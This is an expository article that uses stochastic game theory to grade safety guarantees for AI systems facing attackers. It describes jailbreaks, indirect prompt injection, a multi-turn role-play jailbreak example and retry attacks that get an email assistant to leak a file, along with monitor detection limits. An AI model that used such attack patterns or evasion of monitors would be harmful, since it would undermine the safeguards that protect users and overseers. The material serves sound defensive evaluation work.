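# Almost-sure and positive-probability guarantees in stochastic games, and what they mean for safety claims about AI systems tested by attackers

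## Modelling an attacker and a defender as a stochastic game

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of two opponents who act in rounds, where their moves and chance together determine the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953, and computer scientists later used them to study machines that must work correctly in environments nobody controls. The theory is relevant to AI safety claims because developers who test a system against attackers and call it safe usually don't specify whether they mean that harm is impossible, that it has probability zero, or only that it might be avoided.

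The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a typical case. Attackers tried to manipulate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, working as a browser agent, in 129 test scenarios, using inputs such as hidden text on a web page, and succeeded in none. That result fits all three readings. A system that can never fail would always produce it, and a system that fails independently in one scenario out of a thousand would produce it about 88 percent of the time. Separating the readings requires a model of who moves, what each side knows and where chance comes in.

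### States, moves and plays

*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) gives the usual definition. The game has a finite set of states, and each player has at least one available move in every state. When player 1 picks move a and player 2 picks move b in state s, a transition function p gives the probability p(s, a, b)(t) that the next state is t. A play is an endless sequence of states in which each state is a possible successor of the one before. Games that stop also fit this definition, because a final state can lead back to itself.

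If every pair of moves leads to exactly one next state, the game is deterministic. Otherwise it is stochastic, and the players' moves determine only the probability of each possible next state. Chance then makes moves but has no objective. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) counts it as half a player, so a game with two opponents and chance is a "2½-player game".

In a turn-based game, at most one player has a real choice in any state. In a game with simultaneous moves, both players choose at once, without seeing each other's choice. The distinction depends more on information than on timing, so two moves an hour apart count as simultaneous if the second player cannot find out what the first one did. Real intrusions can be of either kind. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) analyses one contest over a computer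 network under three assumptions: the attacker learns the defender's latest protective move exactly, has only a probabilistic belief about it, or knows nothing reliable about it.

### Strategies and the probabilities they produce

A strategy is a rule for choosing a move after every possible history of the game. A deterministic strategy specifies a single move after each history, while a randomised strategy specifies a probability for each possible move, and the move is drawn at random with those probabilities.

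De Alfaro and colleagues describe a snowball fight that shows why choosing moves at random can matter. In each round, player 1 throws at the left or right window, and at the same moment player 2 chooses a window to stand behind. If player 1 follows a deterministic plan, player 2 can work out each throw in advance and stand at the other window. If player 1 instead tosses a coin before each throw, player 2 escapes a single round with probability 1/2 and n rounds with probability 1/2ⁿ, whatever she does. Randomising brings no such gain in turn-based games, where both players see everything that has happened so far.

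One strategy alone does not yield probabilities. It takes a starting state and a pair: a strategy σ for the defender and a strategy τ for the attacker. If the game is in state s after history h, the probability that state t comes next is the sum, over all pairs of moves a and b, of

σ(h)(a) × τ(h)(b) × p(s, a, b)(t).

Multiplying these sums step by step gives the probability of any finite history. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, explain how those probabilities determine the probability of events defined over an entire infinite play, such as never entering a certain state. A claim that "the chance of harm is 1 percent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the defence and the attack.

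If the defender's strategy depends only on the current state, holding it fixed leaves a single-player problem in which the attacker searches for the best reply. This is roughly the position of a red team, a group that attacks a finished product to find its faults.

### What each side is trying to do

An objective is the set of plays that count as a win. A reachability objective contains the plays that enter a given set of states, the target, at some time. A safety objective contains the plays that never enter a given set. Let H be the set of harm states. The attacker wants the play to enter H, and the defender wants it to stay out forever.

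Each of these two objectives is the negation of the other, because every play either enters H at some time or never does. Chatterjee and Henzinger write this as Safe(U) = Ω \ Reach(S \ U), where S is the set of all states, U the set of safe states and Ω the set of all plays. For any pair of strategies, the probability of reaching H and the probability of avoiding it therefore add up to 1.

A win for the attacker is easier to observe than a win for the defender, though. The attacker has won as soon as the game visits H, but a finite stretch of play can show that the defender has won only if the game reaches a state from which H is unreachable.

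Computer security research already uses such games. In *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024), the attacker tries to take over one of several target machines in a network, and the defender places traps and fake targets to prevent it. *Shielded Analysis* (2026) divides the states into those where the defender moves and those where the adversary moves, and marks some as unsafe. Either player can bring the game into an unsafe state, the adversary by attacking and the defender by responding badly. Bad responses by the defender carry over directly to AI systems, where the harmful act is normally an output of the defender.

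In *Secure-by-synthesis network with active deception and temporal logic specifications* (2020), the defender can also have its own target, since its objective can be either to stay inside a set of states or to reach one. The paper raises a mixed case for later study, in which the network stays safe with probability one while the attacker has a positive probability of entering a honeypot, a decoy machine that lures intruders.

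For a language model, the natural target is finishing the user's task. Without that target, the defender could win by refusing every request. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training game that rules out this solution. One model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites harmful and harmless requests to mislead the defender, and as defender, it answers them. The defender loses reward for giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request.

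### A language model as the defender

In an attack on a language model, the state is the text so far: the developer's instructions, the conversation, and any documents or web pages the system has read. The attacker moves by adding to this text. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes two routes. In a jailbreak, the user writes prompts meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as role-play. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, and the user is often the victim.

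Play is mostly turn-based, and an attack can take several turns. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a conversation as a tree of alternating moves in which each path ends in a safe exchange, a block or a jailbreak. In its example, an attacker asks the model to play a character called ExplodoBot. The model declines and offers a safer tip, but the attacker then asks how ExplodoBot might explain smoke. If the model accepts this follow-up, the jailbreak succeeds one turn later. A defence based only on the next reply doesn't account for this, which is why the theory defines strategies over whole histories.

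During the defender's turn, the model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If one token is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 10 times as likely at temperature 2 and 10,000 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. NIST lists changing the temperature as something some attackers can do. If users can set the temperature, the game should treat it as one of the attacker's moves rather than part of the defender's strategy.

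One can treat these draws as the defender's randomised moves or, once the developer has frozen the model, as chance. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, in effect take the second view. For a fixed prompt, they follow generation from one partial reply to the next and aim to add up the probabilities of all continuations that a judge labels harmful. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10³⁵ continuations eight tokens long, which is far too many to evaluate, so they keep at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps.

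They tried this on four openly available models and 100 harmful requests. No attack succeeded on any model under greedy decoding, but the harmful probability inside the truncated tree was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The dropped branches could only add to these figures. The exact values deserve little weight, because all four models are small by 2026 standards and eight tokens give a judge little to go on. Whatever the exact values, a refusal is one play, and other plays from the same prompt may have substantial probability.

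The defender also includes safeguards around the model, such as a second model that screens inputs and outputs. These can make more difference than the model itself. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. The attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent of the time against the same model with improved safeguards. In the game, these are two defender strategies facing the same kind of attacker.

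Such percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of tested cases in which an attack works within a stated number of attempts. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether an attack has worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only once the tester has specified the harmful goals, the attacker's resources and the criterion of success. The judge's decisions only approximate that criterion.

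*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how imperfect a judge can be. It repeated unchanged requests several times and measured the attack success rate in three ways. The rate was 100 percent when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50 percent when the model Qwen3 graded the answers, and 42 percent in an informal manual review. Changing the judge in effect changes the set H, so a claim about avoiding one version of H need not hold for another.

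### One defender strategy, every attacker

Every guarantee has the form "there is a defender strategy σ such that, for every attacker strategy τ, the play avoids H". The several grades of guarantee differ in how strongly they assert that the play avoids H, but "there is" always comes before "for every".

The claim that every attack has some defence is much weaker than the claim that one defence works against every attack. Patching can establish only the weaker claim. Liu and colleagues describe conventional safety training as a cycle in which attackers exploit a fixed model and developers then repair the faults those attacks exposed. Each repair may fully block the attack that prompted it and still leave the model vulnerable to the next one.

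A small example with invented numbers shows the gap. A developer can run filter X or filter Y, an attacker can use attack A or attack B, and each entry is the probability of harm for one filter and one attack.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter X | 0 | 0.04 |
| Filter Y | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Filter X holds the probability of harm to 0.01 or less against attack A, and filter Y does the same against attack B. But the developer has to deploy a filter before the attack arrives. In the worst case X allows 0.04 and Y allows 0.03, so the best guarantee from a single filter is 0.03. The system can do better by choosing a filter at random for each request. If it picks X with probability 1/3 and Y with probability 2/3, the probability of harm is 0.02 under either attack.

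That improvement depends on the moves being simultaneous. If the attacker can tell which filter is running before choosing an attack, the attacker uses B against X and A against Y. The probability of harm then rises to about 0.033, which is higher than if the developer had always run Y.

"For every attacker" thus includes attackers who know the defender's complete strategy, including the probability of each action. They cannot know the result of a random draw before it happens. This is a harsh assumption, and *Secure-by-synthesis network with active deception and temporal logic specifications* points out that a strategy that must hold against all attackers can be overcautious against any particular one. But the assumption is close to the situation of a public AI product, which strangers can study for months after release, while the developer's own tests try only some attackers.

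A guarantee against "every attacker" covers only strategies that use the moves in the game. NIST distinguishes attackers who can only send queries, those who can edit the documents a system reads, and those who can alter the AI model's parameters. A guarantee for a game with the first kind of attacker does not cover a deployment that faces the second.

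## Five grades of guarantee, from certain to merely possible

Strategies that work against every opponent can differ in how reliably they work. In *Concurrent Omega-Regular Games*, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2000) distinguish several degrees of reliability, and the scale below uses five of them. Let σ be a strategy of the player who wants the guarantee, τ a strategy of the opponent, and Φ the objective, either reachability or safety. Pr(Φ) is the probability that the play meets Φ when the players use σ and τ from a given starting state. The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ∀ means "for every".

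| Grade | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | ∃σ ∀τ: every possible play meets Φ | One strategy meets the objective on every play, whatever the opponent does |
| Almost-sure | ∃σ ∀τ: Pr(Φ) = 1 | One strategy meets it with probability exactly 1 against every opponent |
| Limit-sure | ∀ε > 0 ∃σ ∀τ: Pr(Φ) ≥ 1 − ε | For every tolerance ε, some strategy fails with probability at most ε |
| Bounded positive | ∃σ ∃c > 0 ∀τ: Pr(Φ) ≥ c | One strategy keeps the probability at or above a fixed floor c |
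| Positive | ∃σ ∀τ: Pr(Φ) > 0 | One strategy keeps the probability above zero, perhaps with no common floor |

A play is possible if each of its steps has positive probability under σ and τ. Each grade implies the ones below it. For example, a limit-sure guarantee includes a strategy for tolerance 1/2, and that strategy provides a floor of 1/2 on the probability of success.

Two of the differences are in the order of the quantifiers. An almost-sure guarantee needs a single strategy that satisfies every tolerance, while a limit-sure guarantee lets the player choose a new strategy for each tolerance. A bounded positive guarantee fixes the floor c before the opponent chooses τ, while under a positive guarantee the opponent chooses τ first and the probability of success can depend on that choice.

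Game theorists usually work with the value of a game, which is the highest probability of success that the player can guarantee or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing (the supremum over σ of the infimum over τ of Pr(Φ)). The player has a limit-sure guarantee exactly when the value is 1, and a bounded positive guarantee exactly when it is above 0. A value of 1 is easy to mistake for an almost-sure guarantee, and at least one paper on language-model safety explains "almost surely" as a probability approaching one.

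De Alfaro and Henzinger also define an even weaker mode, in which at least one possible play meets the objective, even if all such plays together have probability zero. This mode rules out very little, and the five grades above are enough for the rest of the argument.

### A hit that is certain in probability but not on every play

The snowball fight with two windows, which de Alfaro and colleagues call left-or-right, shows the difference between the top two grades. If player 1 chooses a window by coin toss before each throw, player 2 survives n rounds with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability that she survives forever is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so it is zero. Player 1 therefore has an almost-sure guarantee of hitting her.

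Player 1 has no sure guarantee. If player 2 also chooses her window by tossing a coin, every throw has some chance of missing, whatever player 1 does, so an endless play in which every throw misses is possible. That play has probability zero, but a sure guarantee allows no exceptions.

Hidden information can produce the same gap even when no opponent moves during play. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a player who has to name the card missing from a standard deck. He can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as he likes before guessing once. If he keeps looking until 51 different cards have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average, he can name the missing card correctly. This strategy wins with probability 1, but the win isn't sure, because the draws could in principle go on forever without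 showing one of those 51 cards.

### Getting home with any probability below one

In left-or-right, player 1 loses nothing by missing, because he can throw again. The difference between almost-sure and limit-sure winning appears when each attempt carries a small risk of losing for good. De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate this with a second snowball game, hide-or-run.

A runner hides behind a small hill and wants to get home. The thrower has exactly one snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, and at the same moment the thrower waits or throws:

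- If he runs while she waits, he gets home.
- If he hides while she throws, she has wasted her snowball, and he can walk home safely.
- If he runs while she throws, she hits him, and he never gets home.
- If he hides while she waits, they play another round.

Suppose the runner runs with the same small probability p in every round. The thrower can throw only once, and whichever round she chooses, he runs in that round with probability p, so her chance of hitting him is at most p. If she never throws, he gets home with probability 1, because the probability that he stays hidden for n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. Either way, he gets home with probability at least 1 − p.

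Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, calculate the exact probability for a thrower who throws with probability x in each round. Let h be the probability that the runner gets home. He can succeed in the present round in two ways, or the game can start again from the same position, so

h = p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x + (1 − p)(1 − x)h.

For any p above zero, solving this equation gives

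h = 1 − px / (p + x − px).

At x = 0 the runner eventually gets home with probability 1. His chance h falls as x rises, reaching its minimum of 1 − p at x = 1, where the thrower throws immediately. Since the runner behaves the same way each round, the thrower cannot do better by changing x between rounds.

The runner can thus get home with probability 99 percent by running with probability 0.01 each round, and 99.9 percent by running with probability 0.001. He can get as close to 100 percent as he likes, which makes the guarantee limit-sure. But no strategy guarantees 100 percent against every thrower. As long as the game is undecided, the runner has hidden and the thrower has waited in every round, so any strategy of his amounts to a list of running probabilities, one per round. If they are all zero, the thrower waits forever and he never gets home. Otherwise there is a first round in which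 he might run. The thrower knows his strategy, so she waits until that round and then throws, hitting him with the same probability that he runs, which is above zero.

This gap depends on what the players can see. De Alfaro and Henzinger report that the almost-sure and limit-sure grades coincide in turn-based games. If such a game also has no chance moves, the sure grade coincides with them too. An attack on a language model is mostly turn-based, so the gap matters mainly when one side hides something from the other, such as which safeguard is running.

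A variant of the card game shows how hidden information can have this effect. Instead of removing a card, someone adds a duplicate, so the deck has 53 cards. The player can draw for a long time and then name the card that has appeared most often. The longer he draws, the more likely he is to be right, but Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a wrong card can still be ahead when he guesses, however long he waits. The guarantee is limit-sure and not almost-sure because each draw is only statistical evidence, whereas in the missing-card game, seeing a card rules it out for certain.

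The gap can also come from a lack of coordination among defenders. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots trying to pass a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides while the guard scans one of them. If one robot crosses alone, the team wins unless the guard is scanning that robot, in which case the team can try again. If both cross at once, they collide in the narrow doorway and the team loses.

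With a shared coin, the robots can agree each round on which of them will cross. They then get past the guard with probability 1/2 per round, which adds up to an almost-sure guarantee. Without a shared coin, each robot has to randomise on its own. If only one robot might cross in a given round, the guard scans that one. If both might cross, they might collide. Suppose each crosses with probability ε. In each round they succeed with probability ε(1 − ε), collide with probability ε², and otherwise start again. The chance that success comes before a collision is

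ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

So losing the shared coin lowers the grade from almost-sure to limit-sure. Brice and colleagues have in mind components that engineers program together and then ship separately, which could include safeguards that run on different machines.

When a player needs two guarantees at once, the grades can differ even without an opponent. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) gives an example in which a player facing only chance must meet one objective on every play and a second with high probability. Both objectives concern which states recur forever. While meeting the first objective on every play, the player can bring the probability of the second as close to 1 as he likes, but not to exactly 1.

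### The thrower's guarantee, positive but without a floor

A one-round version of left-or-right separates limit-sure from bounded positive. Player 1 throws once, and the game ends. If he chooses a side by tossing a coin, he hits with probability 1/2 wherever player 2 stands. If she also chooses by tossing a coin, he cannot do better than 1/2, so he cannot get near 1.

Hide-or-run shows the difference between positive and bounded positive guarantees when the thrower is the player who wants the guarantee. She wants the runner never to get home, which is a safety objective with "home" as the state to avoid. She meets it either by hitting him or by keeping him behind the hill forever.

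Two simple plans fail. If she throws with the same probability in each round, say 10 percent, she will eventually throw with probability 1, so the runner can stay hidden until she has wasted her snowball. If she stops throwing after round 50, he can hide for 50 rounds and then run safely. She needs some chance of throwing in every round, but also some chance of never throwing.

Both are possible if her throwing probabilities shrink fast enough. Number the rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on. In round j she waits with probability

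q(j) = 2^(−1/2^(j+1))

and throws otherwise. De Alfaro and colleagues use this sequence in their general construction. It makes her throw with probability of about 29 percent in round 0, then 16, 8 and 4 percent, roughly halving each time. The probability that she waits in every round is the product of all the q(j). Multiplying powers of 2 means adding their exponents, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1, so the product is 2⁻¹ = 1/2.

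The proof that this strategy gives her a positive guarantee goes as follows.

1. Take any strategy of the runner. While the game is undecided, it amounts to a list of running probabilities r(0), r(1), r(2) and so on.
2. Suppose every r(j) is zero. The runner then gets home only if she throws. With probability 1/2 she never does, so she meets her objective with probability 1/2.
3. Suppose instead that some r(j) is above zero, and let k be the first round for which this is so. He hides in all earlier rounds. The game reaches round k undecided if she has waited in all of them, which has a probability of at least 1/2.
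4. In round k he runs with probability r(k), and she throws with probability 1 − q(k), which is also above zero. She hits him in that round with a total probability of at least 1/2 × r(k) × (1 − q(k)).
5. This number is above zero, and one of the two cases must hold. Her chance of keeping him from home is therefore above zero against every runner.

But that chance has no positive lower bound, whatever strategy she uses. If she claimed that a strategy kept him from home with probability at least c, for some c above zero, he could run in each round with a constant probability smaller than c. The earlier calculation shows that his chance of failing to get home would then be less than c.

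Against the shrinking sequence he can do something even simpler, which is hide until some late round k and then run. Her chance of hitting him is 29 percent if he runs in round 0, about 0.55 percent if he waits until round 5 and about 0.017 percent if he waits until round 10. Her chance is positive in each case, but he decides how small it is. A defender who can show only that harm is avoidable with some positive probability against each attacker is in the thrower's position, and the attacker may be able to make that probability negligible.

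The thrower also has to keep counting. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that no strategy with limited memory gives her even a positive guarantee. Against such a strategy, the runner can hide whenever she might throw and run whenever she is certain to wait, so he is never hit. If a round comes in which she is certain to wait, he gets home at once. Otherwise, she has some chance of throwing in every round. With limited memory she can use only finitely many throwing probabilities, and the smallest of them is above zero, so she eventually throws with probability 1, while he is hiding. Her shrinking sequence avoids this by using a smaller probability each time.

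### How long the target takes

The top three grades differ in speed as well as reliability. De Alfaro and colleagues compare them for reachability objectives in games with finitely many states.

Under a sure guarantee, the player can reach the target in at most as many rounds as there are states. The winning strategy in effect ranks the states by their distance from the target, and every round moves the play to a lower rank.

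When the guarantee is almost-sure but not sure, there is no deadline, because a run of bad luck can last any number of rounds. The expected time is still bounded. For a suitable strategy, there are a number of rounds K and a probability q > 0 such that, from any point in the play, the player reaches the target within the next K rounds with probability at least q. The probability of needing more than n rounds is then at most (1 − q)^⌊n/K⌋. Adding these probabilities over all n gives an expected time of at most K/q. In left-or-right, K is 1 and q is 1/2, so the hit takes two rounds on average.

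If the guarantee is limit-sure but not almost-sure, the right opponent can make even the expected time infinite, because some share of plays never reaches the target. In hide-or-run, greater reliability also takes longer. Against a thrower who keeps waiting, a runner who wants to be 99 percent safe needs 100 rounds on average before he runs, and 10,000 if he wants to be 99.99 percent safe.

These differences matter for any safeguard that is supposed to catch a problem eventually. Suppose a monitor inspects a network once per round and detects an intruder with probability 1/2 each time, independently of earlier inspections. If the intruder stays in the network, the calculation is the same as in left-or-right, and the monitor detects the intruder with probability 1, after two inspections on average.

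But the almost-sure guarantee has no deadline. The intruder gets through five inspections with probability 1/32, or about 3 percent. A promise to detect the intruder within five rounds would therefore hold with probability 31/32, so adding the deadline lowers the grade from almost-sure to bounded positive.

Harm can also come before detection. If the intruder needs to get through three inspections to copy a database, the copying succeeds with probability 1/8. The monitor still detects every intruder with probability one, because that guarantee is about reaching the state "detected", even if the intruder has already entered the state "data copied". For the safety objective of never losing the data, the defender has a bounded positive guarantee with a floor of 7/8. A monitor that detects the intruder 99 percent of the time at each inspection would reduce the risk to one in a million, which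 is a great practical improvement, but the grade would stay the same.

### Why almost-sure safety is sure safety

In the monitor example, the almost-sure guarantee applies to detection, which is a reachability objective. Any design that gives the defender an almost-sure guarantee of never entering a harm state also gives a sure one. De Alfaro and Henzinger list this among the basic facts about safety games.

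1. Suppose a defender strategy σ avoids the harm states H with probability 1 against every attacker.
2. Suppose, for contradiction, that some possible play under σ and some attacker strategy τ does enter H.
3. The play enters H for the first time after a finite number of steps, say k.
4. Since the play is possible, each of those k steps has a probability above zero.
5. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of k positive numbers, which is itself positive.
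6. The attacker who uses τ therefore causes harm with positive probability, which contradicts the first step.

So if σ avoids harm with probability 1 against every attacker, no possible play contains harm, and σ is a sure strategy. The length of the sequence makes no difference, because even a thousand steps with probability 1/2 each have a combined probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is far too small to observe but still greater than zero.

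The argument fails for reachability objectives because a violation takes infinitely many rounds. Player 2 in left-or-right wins only if player 1 misses in every round, which has probability zero because a product of infinitely many factors of 1/2 is zero. After any finite number of misses, the next throw can still hit her. The proof also requires every possible step of play to have positive probability, as when chance and the players choose from a finite list. If they could draw any real number between 0 and 1, each particular number would have probability zero, and the proof's fifth step would no longer follow.

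If the system makes its choices from finite lists, either harm cannot happen under the developer's strategy, or some attacker can cause it with a probability above zero. A developer making a safety claim therefore cannot truthfully say that harm is possible but has probability zero, although one can say this about an endless series of misses in left-or-right.

In a game with finitely many states and moves, the limit-sure grade coincides with the other two as well. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that if the defender has no sure way to avoid H, an attacker can threaten it by ignoring the state of the game and picking each move at random, with equal probabilities. Whatever the defender does, this attacker has at least some fixed probability q above zero of reaching H within as many rounds as there are states. The defender's chance of staying safe therefore cannot exceed 1 − q, so it cannot come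 arbitrarily close to 1. Brice and colleagues show that almost-sure and limit-sure safety also coincide for teams whose members cannot share random choices, so losing a shared coin doesn't create a gap here the way it did for the two robots.

The fixed probability q can be very small. Suppose the attacker has five moves in each of ten rounds and only one sequence of ten leads to harm. The random attacker finds it about once in ten million games, but an attacker who knows the sequence can succeed every time. We therefore can't infer much about how often harm will occur from the absence of a sure guarantee, because the frequency depends on who is attacking.

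Limit-sure and almost-sure guarantees can differ when a player has infinitely many actions to choose from. Kiefer and colleagues give a counterexample in which the player who wants to stay safe has an endless list of actions. Each action carries half the risk of the one before it, and none is free of risk. If the player starts k places down the list and moves one place further every round, the total risk is at most 1/2ᵏ. With k = 10 that is below 0.1 percent, and a larger k reduces it further. But the first action played already carries some risk, so no strategy brings the total to zero. Repeating any single action forever leads to harm with probability 1. A filter that its operators could tighten without limit, but never make perfectly safe, would have the same structure.

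Finite safety games therefore have three distinct grades. Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure coincide as the highest grade, followed by bounded positive and then positive. The monitor, with its floor of 7/8, has a bounded positive guarantee, and the thrower in hide-or-run has a positive one.

For reachability objectives in finite games, the two lowest grades coincide instead. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, observe that if a player has any strategy that reaches the target with positive probability against every opponent, then choosing all moves uniformly at random does so too. Random play gives every move a positive chance, so any finite sequence of moves that reached the target under the original strategy can still occur. Because the random strategy is the same in every round, the opponent has a best reply among finitely many fixed rules that depend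 only on the current state. The player reaches the target with positive probability against each of these rules, and the smallest of those probabilities is the minimum against any opponent. An attacker who can secure some chance of causing harm against every defence can therefore secure at least a fixed chance by choosing moves at random.

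## How the grades are computed and how the two players' guarantees fit together

In a finite turn-based game, a short algorithm determines, without using any probabilities, whether an attacker has any chance of causing harm. A second algorithm finds the states from which the attacker can cause harm with probability 1.

### A filter, a model and four sets of rules

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model can send email, and an attacker wants it to send a confidential file to an outside address. A filter screens each message before the model reads it. With invented numbers, the game has five states:

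- Ready: the attacker sends an attack or gives up. Giving up leads to Over.
- Filter: the attack passes with probability 0.01. Otherwise the filter blocks it.
- Model: the model complies with probability 0.01. Otherwise it refuses.
- Harm: the file has gone out, and the game stays here.
- Over: the contest has ended without harm, and the game stays here.

The developer has already fixed the filter and the model, so both act as chance, and the defender has no choices left. The rules still have to specify what happens after a block or a refusal.

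If the attacker gets a single attempt, a block or a refusal leads to Over. An attack then causes harm with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

If the attacker can retry without limit, a block or a refusal leads back to Ready. The probability that n attempts all fail is 0.9999ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. An attacker who never stops trying therefore causes harm with probability 1, after 10,000 attempts on average.

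If the developer bans the attacker after three attempts, the state must include the number of attempts used. The game then needs three copies each of Ready, Filter and Model, and the third failure leads to Over. The probability of harm is 1 − 0.9999³, or about 0.0003.

The last version allows unlimited retries, but the mail program, which is ordinary software, now rejects every address outside the company. The model still complies with 1 percent of the attacks that reach it, but the game then returns to Ready, as it does after a refusal. No transition enters Harm, so harm has probability zero.

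### Finding every state from which harm is possible

Webster (2022), in *The Stochastic Arrival Problem*, gives the standard algorithm for positive reachability, which works backwards from the target. With the attacker as the player who wants to reach Harm, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains only the harm states.
2. Add every attacker state with at least one move into the set.
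3. Add every chance state with at least one possible outcome in the set.
4. Add every defender state whose moves all lead into the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing new joins.

The result is the attractor of the harm states. With unlimited retries, Model joins the attractor first, because complying leads to Harm, followed by Filter and then Ready. Over never joins. The single-attempt game has the same attractor. Under the three-attempt ban, all nine copies of Ready, Filter and Model join, whereas with the coded check the attractor contains no state beyond the harm states.

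The attacker has a positive guarantee from every state in the attractor because the play can keep moving to states that joined the attractor earlier. Each state's rank is the round in which it joined, and Harm has rank 0. Above rank 0, an attacker state has a move to a state of lower rank, a chance state leads to one with positive probability, and every move from a defender state leads to one. Ranks cannot fall forever, so the play reaches Harm with positive probability. In the example, Ready has rank 3, and the play descends from it to Harm with probability 1 × 0.01 × 0.01.

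Doyen, Gaba and Guha (2023) note in *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* that the computation's running time grows only in proportion to the number of transitions. A program can look at each transition once and keep a count, for each defender state, of the moves that do not yet lead into the set.

### Finding the states from which harm is almost sure

The attractor includes both states where the attacker gets a single attempt and states where it can retry without limit, since both give it some chance of success. After a failed single attempt, though, the game can stay forever in states where the attacker has no chance. Webster's second algorithm therefore removes states from which the attacker might end up there.

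Let Y be the set of states still under consideration, initially all states. In each round, the algorithm builds an attractor of Harm inside Y with a stricter rule for chance states, which join only if at least one of their outcomes has already joined and all their outcomes lie in Y. The states that joined become the new Y. The algorithm stops when a round removes no states from Y.

The three games in which harm is possible turn out differently:

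- Unlimited retries: the first round removes Over. A failed attempt leads to Ready, which remains, so the second round removes nothing. Harm is almost sure from Ready, Filter and Model.
- A single attempt: the first round removes Over. In the second round, Filter and Model each have an outcome that leads to Over, so they drop out. Ready goes too, because its only moves lead to Filter and Over. Only Harm remains.
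- A ban after three attempts: the first round removes Over, and the second removes the states of the third attempt. The next two rounds remove the second attempt and then the first, which again leaves only Harm.

From every surviving state, the attacker can keep the play within the surviving states, whatever chance and the defender do. Let m be the smallest positive transition probability and n the number of states. By the rank argument, the play reaches Harm within n steps with probability at least mⁿ, and if it doesn't, the attacker starts again from the surviving state the play has reached. In the retry game this bound is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, far below the true rate of one in ten thousand per attempt. Any fixed positive bound is enough to make the probability of failing forever zero.

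Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, state the same computation as one formula, which in the present terms reads

νZ. μY. ( H ∪ Attack(Y) ∪ All(Y) ∪ Chance(Z, Y) ).

Here H is the set of harm states, Attack(Y) contains the attacker states with some move into Y, and All(Y) contains the states from which every transition leads into Y. Chance(Z, Y) contains the chance states whose outcomes all lie in Z and include at least one in Y. The symbol μ means that the inner set Y starts empty and grows until it stops changing, and ν means that the outer set Z starts as the set of all states and shrinks until it stops changing.

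Similar nested computations also work when the players move simultaneously. De Alfaro and colleagues give a linear-time algorithm for finding the states where reaching the target is sure, and quadratic-time algorithms for finding the almost-sure and limit-sure states.

### Most probabilities don't matter, but a missing transition does

Both algorithms check only whether a state has some transition into a set, or whether all its transitions lead there, so neither uses the number 0.01. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that it is enough to label each transition impossible, certain, or somewhere in between. Phalakarn and colleagues leave probabilities out of their definition and have every chance state move to one of its successors uniformly at random.

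Changing the two numbers in the example therefore changes the probability of harm under some rules, but not what each player can guarantee. The table gives the probability of harm when the attacker uses every attempt available.

| Rules | Filter 0.01, model 0.01 | Filter 0.5, model 0.2 | Both one in a million | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹² | Both sides have a bounded positive guarantee |
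| Ban after three attempts | 0.0003 | 0.271 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | Both sides have a bounded positive guarantee |
| Unlimited retries | 1 | 1 | 1 | Harm is almost sure |
| Coded check, unlimited retries | 0 | 0 | 0 | Safety is sure |

Because of this stability, the grade does not reflect how many attempts the attacker needs, which a developer would rightly care about. With unlimited retries, the attacker needs 10 attempts on average in the middle column and a trillion in the next. At one attempt per second, a trillion attempts take more than 30,000 years.

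Small errors in the probabilities do little harm to the numbers either, provided that the set of possible transitions is right. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, compares two games with the same n states and the same possible transitions, whose probabilities differ by at most a factor of 1 + r. The values of the two games then differ by at most

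(1 + r)²ⁿ − 1,

which goes to zero as r does. The bound can be very loose. For the single-attempt game with five states and errors of 1 percent, it allows a difference of about 0.105, although the probability of harm actually changes by only about 0.000002.

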